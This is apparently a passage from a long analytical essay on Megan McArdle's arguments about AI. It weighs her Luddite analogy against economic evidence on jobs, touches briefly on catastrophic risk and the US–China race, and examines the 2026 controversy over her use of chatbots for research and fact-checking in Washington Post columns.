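Economists call the process she described creative destruction, a phrase Joseph Schumpeter made famous in 1942. New products and methods raise living standards while wiping out old firms and jobs, and both effects have the same cause. A loom, for example, makes cloth cheaper because it needs fewer weavers. McArdle's version is more candid than most, because she didn't promise the losers that they would be fine. According to Kay's summary, she also hoped that the break-up of white-collar working cultures would give people more time with their families and more jobs that depend on human connection.

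In her column of 6 May 2025, "If you haven't been worrying about AI, it's time to start preparing", McArdle advised anyone whose job involves "words, data or ideas" to become an "AI prepper", as quoted in Falls Church Independent's *Column by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She put skill with AI tools first in the prepper's "go bag". Goforth's *A Journalist's AI 'Go Bag'* reproduces a passage in which she told readers to spend time every week testing the limits of the newest models, and to try them on a children's book, a new game or cold fusion as well as on their own jobs. She cared less about the results than about readers finding out what the tools could do.

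The writer at Falls Church Independent took her at her word and had ChatGPT write a reply to the column in about five seconds. The reply is bland but competent enough to support her joke that journalists distrust anything that "produces faster, cleaner copy than they can". It also raises a problem with her advice. Skill with AI helps a worker compete with colleagues who lack it, but it can't protect everyone who learns it if the tools stop needing skilled users or if one skilled user can do the work of five.

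### How good is the precedent?

Before McArdle gave her talk, Kevin Drum had attacked this use of the Luddites in a reply to the financier Steven Rattner. Jabberwocking's *Please God, no more about the Luddites* points out that there has been only one Industrial Revolution, and that one success is a poor basis for predicting the next. That revolution mostly replaced muscle, and people moved into work that needed brains. Drum argued that a true artificial intelligence could by definition do whatever a brain can, so it could also fill any new jobs it created, and more cheaply.

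One of Drum's readers objected that he had assumed his conclusion. Nobody would need to hire people if a machine were better at everything, but the dispute is over whether such a machine is coming. The economist Ben Jones, in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, doubts that automation ever takes over everything. If software does nine of the ten steps in a job at almost no cost, the tenth step limits how much gets done, and the person who can do it becomes more valuable. That is roughly what happened after the many inventions since the power loom. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, and the decline did not bring mass unemployment.

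Horses fared differently. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin borrows an example from the economist Wassily Leontief: the number of horses and related animals in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, while the economy grew. A rich economy can stop needing a whole class of worker once engines take over the last task it was useful for. Whether people are like farmhands or like horses depends on whether AI leaves a tenth step for them to do. McArdle's premises conflict here, because the more of a columnist's or a lawyer's work she expects AI to do, the less AI resembles a loom, and the less she can learn from what happened after looms were introduced.

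### Who controls the machines, and who gains

Historians sympathetic to the Luddites say that McArdle, like most people, misunderstands their cause. In Nottinghamshire, the Luddites often broke the frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods and left other frames alone. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that they were skilled workers who objected to a few owners, backed by the state, using machines to take control of their livelihoods. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the movement, applies this view to the present in Bateman and Merchant (2026). He has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, and he sees employers using new technology as leverage to make work less skilled and less secure.

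If that is right, McArdle is arguing against halting progress, which many critics aren't demanding. Brookings wants rules on how employers may monitor workers and on where AI may replace human decisions, and a country could adopt those and still get richer. She could reply that people who win a say over new machines tend to use it to protect themselves, as the doctors and lawyers in the Coyote Blog post do, which leaves their patients and clients worse off. So it matters a good deal who gets the say. A rule that lets patients appeal against an automated refusal of treatment is different from one that reserves routine paperwork for lawyers, and the history of the Luddites gives no reason to reject both.

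The distribution of the gains is a harder problem for her. Economists distinguish a change that leaves everyone better off from one in which the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. For a long time, industrialisation met only the second standard. The economic historian Robert Allen reported in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per British worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. A weaver's children could grow old before much of the benefit reached them. McArdle admits this, and her talk depends on her doing so. But if the gains are as large as she expects, they would be ample to compensate the losers, and her argument gives no reason against doing so.

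She has tended to rely on averages. The rise in every fifth of households that she cited in 2024 is compatible with heavy losses in particular towns. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found such losses in American districts exposed to Chinese imports, where employment stayed low for a decade or more. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, whom Newton interviewed in 2026 for *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, rejects the predictions of mass unemployment but thinks politicians have let the American safety net deteriorate. Someone can agree with McArdle about the long run and still want a much larger welfare state than she does.

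The gains might also be small. Jones's one nightmare, according to Kellogg Insight, involves mediocre AI. Acemoglu and his colleague Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines just good enough to replace a worker but barely cheaper or better. When an automated telephone line replaces a competent clerk, for example, the clerk loses a job and customers gain almost nothing. McArdle assumes in her talk that large losses come with large gains, as they eventually did with textiles.

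### White-collar work since 2024

In the professional-class column, McArdle cited a count of 4,600 AI-related layoffs over nine months and predicted that the number would get "bigger still". The total had reached 88,000 by July 2026, according to *Here's why I'm still not panicking about AI, 88,000 layoffs later* (Rogers, 2026). Rogers blamed the weak job market on hype about AI rather than on AI itself.

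Both sides can use that figure. It is about nineteen times the one she cited, though the two may not cover comparable periods. But it is small compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Such counts also depend on the reasons companies give. A firm that hired too many people may prefer to attribute its layoffs to AI, and another may not disclose that software replaced its staff.

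Layoff figures also exclude people whom firms never hire. The Glittering Eye had predicted in reply to McArdle that AI would take entry-level professional work first, eventually causing a shortage of senior people, since junior engineers become senior ones. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported signs of this in American payroll records. They found that since late 2022 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. This is the best support for McArdle's forecast, but it covers a narrower group than the professional class, since few of these young workers yet have a high-status job to defend.

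Susskind (2025) argued in a lecture at Gresham College that AI showed few signs of dramatically changing the number of jobs and more signs of changing what they consist of. On this evidence, McArdle was right to tell people to prepare and right about the direction of change. But by mid-2026, layoff counts had not shown the mass displacement she assumes in her talk.

### Catastrophic risk and the race with China

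McArdle told the TED audience that she was setting doomsday scenarios aside because she could not assess them. Keeping powerful AI systems from causing such catastrophic harm is known as the AI safety problem. To her credit, she was frank about leaving it out, but the omission limits what the Luddite argument can establish.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of such harm for two decades, made the opposing case at TED in 2023. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he asks listeners to expect only that the first critical attempt to control a system smarter than its makers will go badly, not to accept his "exact predictions of exact disasters". He reasons that such a system will differ in important ways from the weaker ones its makers practised on. He compares the situation to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, whose winning moves nobody can predict.

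A person who accepts this may agree with everything McArdle says about jobs. The Luddites lost their trade and their descendants became rich, but that could happen only because there were descendants. McArdle wants to press on for the sake of future generations, who would lose most in a catastrophe. Suppose the benefits of AI would last a thousand years. A ten-year pause would give up about 1 per cent of them, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. The sum is crude and ignores people alive now who would die waiting for a cure. Someone might also deny that a pause would reduce the danger at all, but the history of textiles can't settle these arguments about safety.

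A risk isn't zero just because it is hard to assess. McArdle accepted this about medicine in 2009, when she opposed price controls for the sake of future drugs, even though nobody could name or count them.

In the spring of 2025, McArdle went on a podcast to explain why the United States needs to win the AI race with China, according to The Dispatch's *Why America Needs to Win the AI War*. Competition with China is the usual reason for thinking that a pause would fail. If Chinese laboratories would carry on, an American pause gives away the lead and may leave the world no safer. The standard reply is that racing adds to the danger, because a laboratory afraid of coming second has less time for testing, and that winning is worth little if nobody can control the winning system. This reply is strong only if the risk of losing control is substantial, a question McArdle had set aside at TED.

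In the spring of 2026 she returned to the subject as a host, discussing with Damir Marusic, an editor in the Post's opinion section, the risks of AI, whether its development is inevitable and how the United States can stay ahead of China. The Washington Post's *The temperature is rising on AI. What comes next?* cites as one reason for the discussion Mythos, a new Anthropic model that could find hidden weaknesses in critical software. A danger of that kind is much easier to assess than human extinction, because engineers can count the weaknesses and try to fix them.

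Her other interviews show which topics she thinks are worth discussing, but not necessarily what she believes about them. In The Washington Post's *An economist explains why he's still 'bullish on America'* (2026), she talked to the economist Tyler Cowen about talent and competition; the title describes his view. She discussed how to govern AI with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, in The Washington Post's *Where AI will be in a year — and in a decade*. The March 2026 episode notes for her other podcast, Central Air, list Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. He discussed how the public sector should make rules for its own use of AI. A month earlier, Ross Douthat, whom Gemini had declined to praise in 2024, urged the hosts to pay more attention to AI when he appeared on the podcast.

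## The dispute over her use of AI in journalism

In May 2025, in a passage Goforth reproduces, McArdle warned readers that it was "not enough" to use AI as "a slightly better Google". On 27 March 2026 she described on X how she uses AI in her own work, and many other writers were furious.

The Handbasket's *Refusing to accept an AI-poisoned future of journalism* gives the fullest version of her list of uses for AI. She has it find things to read, explain confusing parts of academic papers, transcribe interviews, argue against the thesis of a column, suggest cuts when she runs over length, sharpen her podcast questions and "perform a final fact check on columns and editorials". The mention of editorials suggests that she also writes some of the Post's unsigned ones. She advised other journalists to treat a chatbot as an intern who also does a first edit and checks facts. She said they should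 use it for grunt work, not to "inspire" them. Khanya Mtshali, a hostile critic at Africa Is a Country, confirmed that McArdle was emphatic about not taking ideas from AI. McArdle had also asked a chatbot for a column in her own style, as an experiment, and threw the result away because it didn't sound like her.

Matthew Cole, who teaches, wrote on X that his students offer the same defence when caught: they used AI only for brainstorming, outlining and editing, which is "most of what writing is". The exchange had about 602,000 views when Hanania (2026) reproduced it in *Let Bad Writers Use AI to Compose Text*. A philosopher at Rutgers University said that a healthier media culture would "at the very least get her fired".

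McArdle's posts came at a bad time. The Wall Street Journal had just profiled a Fortune journalist who had published more than 600 stories in about eight months, many of them from AI drafts. Three days after her posts, the New York Times told readers that a freelance reviewer's AI tool had added material from a Guardian review to his copy. On 1 April Foster, who writes the newsletter Today in Tabs, published "Who Goes AI?", a parody of Dorothy Thompson's 1941 essay "Who Goes Nazi?". It sorted journalists by character, and its verdict on McArdle was that AI "couldn't be worse at her job than she is", an insult that has no bearing on whether her methods are sound.

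McArdle answered in the Post on 5 April with "I told the internet I use AI. Boy, was it mad." She wrote that many people believe using AI at any stage means "outsourcing your thinking to a machine". She disagreed but thought they were asking important questions, such as what writing is for and which uses of AI serve that purpose. Her own answer, quoted in *Using AI to write isn’t always wrong and other heresies* (Ingram, 2026), is that her kind of writing is "a way that humans learn together". She therefore never uses AI to outline or draft. She gives it tedious jobs, like finding data "buried in the footnotes", and roles such as sounding board that "other humans have always played for writers". She added that anyone who uses Google already lets an algorithm shape what they know.

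The purpose she names doesn't determine which uses of AI are acceptable. If people write to learn together, readers lose nothing when software finds the sources, as long as the sources are good. But the writer should be learning too, and much of that learning happens while looking for sources.

### Is research thinking?

In a reply quoted in Every's *Writing With AI Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), the journalist Charlotte Alter wrote, "Research is thinking. Outlining is thinking. Writing is thinking," and said that whatever share AI does is "less thinking done by you". Her argument is too broad, because it would also rule out the help columnists have long had from researchers and editors. Ingram, a journalist for more than 40 years, asks whether he may still get help from a colleague. Alter also treats thinking as a fixed amount. A columnist who saves an afternoon of searching could spend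 it reading the papers more closely or writing another column. In *Should journalists use AI for writing?*, Simon (2026) fears that news outlets will mostly use the time saved to publish more, because they compete on volume.

A narrower but stronger complaint concerns McArdle's use of AI to find sources. Jerusalem Demsas, the founder of The Argument, notes in her article *Yeah, this is going to suck* that hunting through useless sources for a good one is often part of writing. McArdle says that she rarely reads AI summaries, so she still does the reading herself, but she has given up some control over which sources she sees. Her 2024 complaint about Gemini's slanted answers applies more strongly to a reading list, because a writer can't see the papers that the chatbot left out. But a left-leaning model may be especially useful when she wants objections to a libertarian column.

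Her rule against taking ideas from AI is also difficult to keep. Requarth (2026) argues in *Feels like thinking* that writers will insist their ideas are their own, even though research suggests they may not be able to tell. In psychology experiments that Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published in 1989, people took turns naming items in a category, and some later listed other people's items as their own. A columnist who spends an hour arguing with a chatbot could honestly make the same mistake.

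### Checking facts with a tool that invents them

Several journalists replied that chatbots make things up and so are useless for fact-checking. Ars Technica, a technology site, had recently fired its senior AI reporter over a February story containing AI-fabricated quotations, according to Talking Biz News' *Ars Technica fires reporter for AI-fabricated quotes*. In May the New York Times admitted that it had printed an AI tool's summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, as a direct quotation. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the note in which the paper said the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

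In both cases the false words came from the AI. Using AI to check a finished draft carries a different risk. If a chatbot wrongly questions a true statement, the writer loses a few minutes looking it up. If it misses an error, the draft is no worse, unless the writer has come to rely on it. Suppose a draft contains ten errors and McArdle would find eight of them herself. A chatbot that catches half of the other two leaves one. But if she grows careless and finds only five, the same chatbot leaves two or three, when she would have missed only two on her own.

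In *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?*, Navaroli (2026) describes how that reliance could go wrong. She thought she remembered reading about a journalist who had trained a language model on their own blog, and Google's AI search summary gave the same account. She concluded that her memory was false only after she asked Gemini for a source and it could not supply one. Her precaution resembles the rule at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that treats anything AI generates as unverified.

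The claim that chatbots can't help with checking at all is too strong. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks they are becoming more reliable as companies connect them to web search and document retrieval (Abu-Fadel, *Chatbots*, 2026). Ingram says McArdle uses hers as a supplementary checker. None of these critics identified an error that AI had put into one of her columns. Another use she lists, having AI explain confusing passages in papers, is riskier because she is badly placed to judge an explanation of something she doesn't understand.

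### The Post's policy

Becca Rothfeld, a New Yorker critic who had recently left the Post, accused McArdle of blatantly violating the paper's standards policy and asked readers to complain to its standards desk. In *new writing + a scandal in plain sight* (2026), Rothfeld bases the charge on three passages of the policy.

One of them reads, "We are transparent about how and when we use AI." Rothfeld says McArdle had attached no notes to her columns explaining her use of it. McArdle did tell the public herself, first on X and then in the Post, but a general statement made in the spring of 2026 couldn't inform people when they read her earlier columns, and it didn't explain how she used AI in a particular piece. Poynter, a journalism institute, says a disclosure policy should be transparent about exactly how AI was used in the content. McArdle fell short of that standard. The Post's sentence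 is looser, since "we" may refer to the newspaper, and the policy, as Rothfeld quotes it, doesn't require a note on every article.

Another passage requires total attribution of "material from other media" and forbids plagiarism. Rothfeld applies it by saying that McArdle often asks AI for story ideas, but that claim contradicts both McArdle's advice to journalists and Mtshali's account of the posts. Rothfeld may have been thinking of McArdle's requests for objections to her own thesis. In any case, the passage is about telling readers what a reporter saw and what came from elsewhere, such as a wire service, and Rothfeld gives no example of McArdle copying anything.

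The remaining passage gives Post reporters "primary responsibility for reporting, writing and fact-checking their stories". Reporters can have primary responsibility and still get help, and a final check by AI doesn't show that McArdle skipped her own checks. So the charge about disclosure has some force, and the other two have little. The Post doesn't appear to have responded to Rothfeld publicly, and it continued to publish McArdle's column.

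McArdle could easily disclose her use of AI. Navaroli suggests small icons for different kinds of AI use, linked to a page that explains them. Ingram is torn about whether research or transcription needs a notice, since nobody discloses a Google search.

### The intern's job

McArdle's comparison of a chatbot to an intern annoyed people who had been interns. Marisa Kabas, who runs The Handbasket, pointed out that younger journalists often do what McArdle calls grunt work, and asked how they would get started if machines took it over. Mtshali found it hard not to feel taunted, since many talented writers had lost their livelihoods while McArdle had a salary and a staff supporting her.

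News employers were already interested in using AI. CJR's *How Journalists Can Make AI Work for Them* (2026) described disputes from the Cleveland Plain Dealer to the Associated Press, in which reporters resisted managers who wanted AI used in reporting and drafting. The Post planned Ember, an AI writing coach for amateur contributors to its opinion pages. Government Technology's *The Washington Post will let amateur writers submit opinion columns* said that people who knew the project had told the New York Times it "could automate several functions normally provided by human editors".

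This objection gets stronger as the tools improve, so it fits badly with the claim that chatbots can't check facts. A chatbot that can't check facts threatens human fact-checkers' jobs only if employers will accept worse work, though some might. The objection also applies mainly to what publishers may do, because one columnist's habits won't decide how many interns they hire. McArdle has never promised that journalists' jobs will be safe, and she expects that AI may take her own.

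Demsas thought the reaction was more about the future of journalism than about McArdle, who had not proposed replacing anyone. Demsas compared the reaction to the American Federation of Musicians' fight against recorded music in the 1940s. Live music survived and its revenue eventually soared, but many working musicians lost their jobs in bars and restaurants to jukeboxes and radios. She argued that a person can obstruct progress and still have a legitimate grievance. McArdle had said something similar about the Luddites at TED, but with less sympathy for the people losing out.

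Yglesias (2026) defended the use of AI in *Journalists should use A.I. more*, replying that some promising reporting never gets done because the money that once paid for editorial support is gone. He argued that AI could help good reporters who struggle to write, especially in covering state and local government. His defence suits a small local paper better than it suits the Post, whose owner is one of the richest people in the world.

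### Rules for opinion pages

McArdle's practice is close to the rules at The Argument, which bans AI from writing its articles but encourages staff to use it for research, data analysis and preliminary fact-checking. The magazine also employs a human fact-checker. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, would let AI write the text too. He thinks the only ethical failing would be hiding its use, because readers and publishers might consider that relevant. Kabas rejects all these uses, arguing that the process of writing is the purpose.

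Readers fall somewhere in between. Simon cites Reuters Institute research in which 43 per cent of Americans were comfortable with news produced mostly by a journalist with some help from AI, but only 25 per cent with news produced mostly by AI under human oversight. He acknowledges that respondents may picture very different kinds of help.

AI-written text was already appearing on opinion pages. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, used Pangram, a program that detects AI text, to check 45,000 opinion pieces from the Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. It found that they were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI-written text. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) used Pangram to check a month of guest columns in the same three papers, and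 the program rated 10 of the 310 columns as at least 80 per cent AI. Detectors make mistakes, and both studies concern AI-written text, which McArdle says she doesn't publish.

The papers responded differently. The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended an article that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, saying that the argument must be the author's own and the author must have the standing to make it. The Times forbids AI in "developing and drafting guest essays". The Post makes guest writers confirm that their work was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software", according to the longer text of Albergotti's report at beSpacific. Read literally, that would forbid a spell-checker. The rule is also stricter than the practice that McArdle, a staff member, openly follows.

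### One column, from research to fact-check

Suppose McArdle writes a column against a city's plan to cap rents. She gets the idea from the news, as her rule requires, and asks a chatbot to find research. It finds a 2019 paper on San Francisco by the economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian. Kabas would already object. The Argument would encourage the search, and Hanania would accept it.

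The paper reports that landlords whose buildings came under rent control cut the rental housing they supplied by 15 per cent. McArdle then asks the chatbot for the best case against her thesis. It points out that rent control also made tenants in those buildings more likely to stay in their homes, and she writes a paragraph in reply. She would call this using the chatbot as a sounding board. Rothfeld could fairly call it taking an idea from a machine, since a good objection is an idea. McArdle's distinction is least clear here.

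McArdle writes her drafts herself, as The Argument requires of its staff. Richard Hanania would let AI write them if she told her readers. When a draft is 100 words too long, she asks AI to suggest cuts and chooses among them. The Financial Times bars AI from the writing process, and in August 2026 it added a note to a guest column after conceding that AI had shortened it. A guest writer at The Washington Post who accepted AI's cuts might not be able to sign the paper's declaration.

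If McArdle, while tightening a sentence, wrote that rent control cut San Francisco's rental housing by 15 per cent, when the figure covers only the buildings newly under control, a chatbot given the paper could well catch the mistake. At The Argument, a human fact-checker would then check the claim, while Rothfeld would want McArdle to do the checking herself. If the column then appeared without a note about the chatbot, Hanania would have no complaint, because McArdle wrote every sentence, but Rothfeld would, because readers couldn't tell that a chatbot had found the study and supplied the objection to it.
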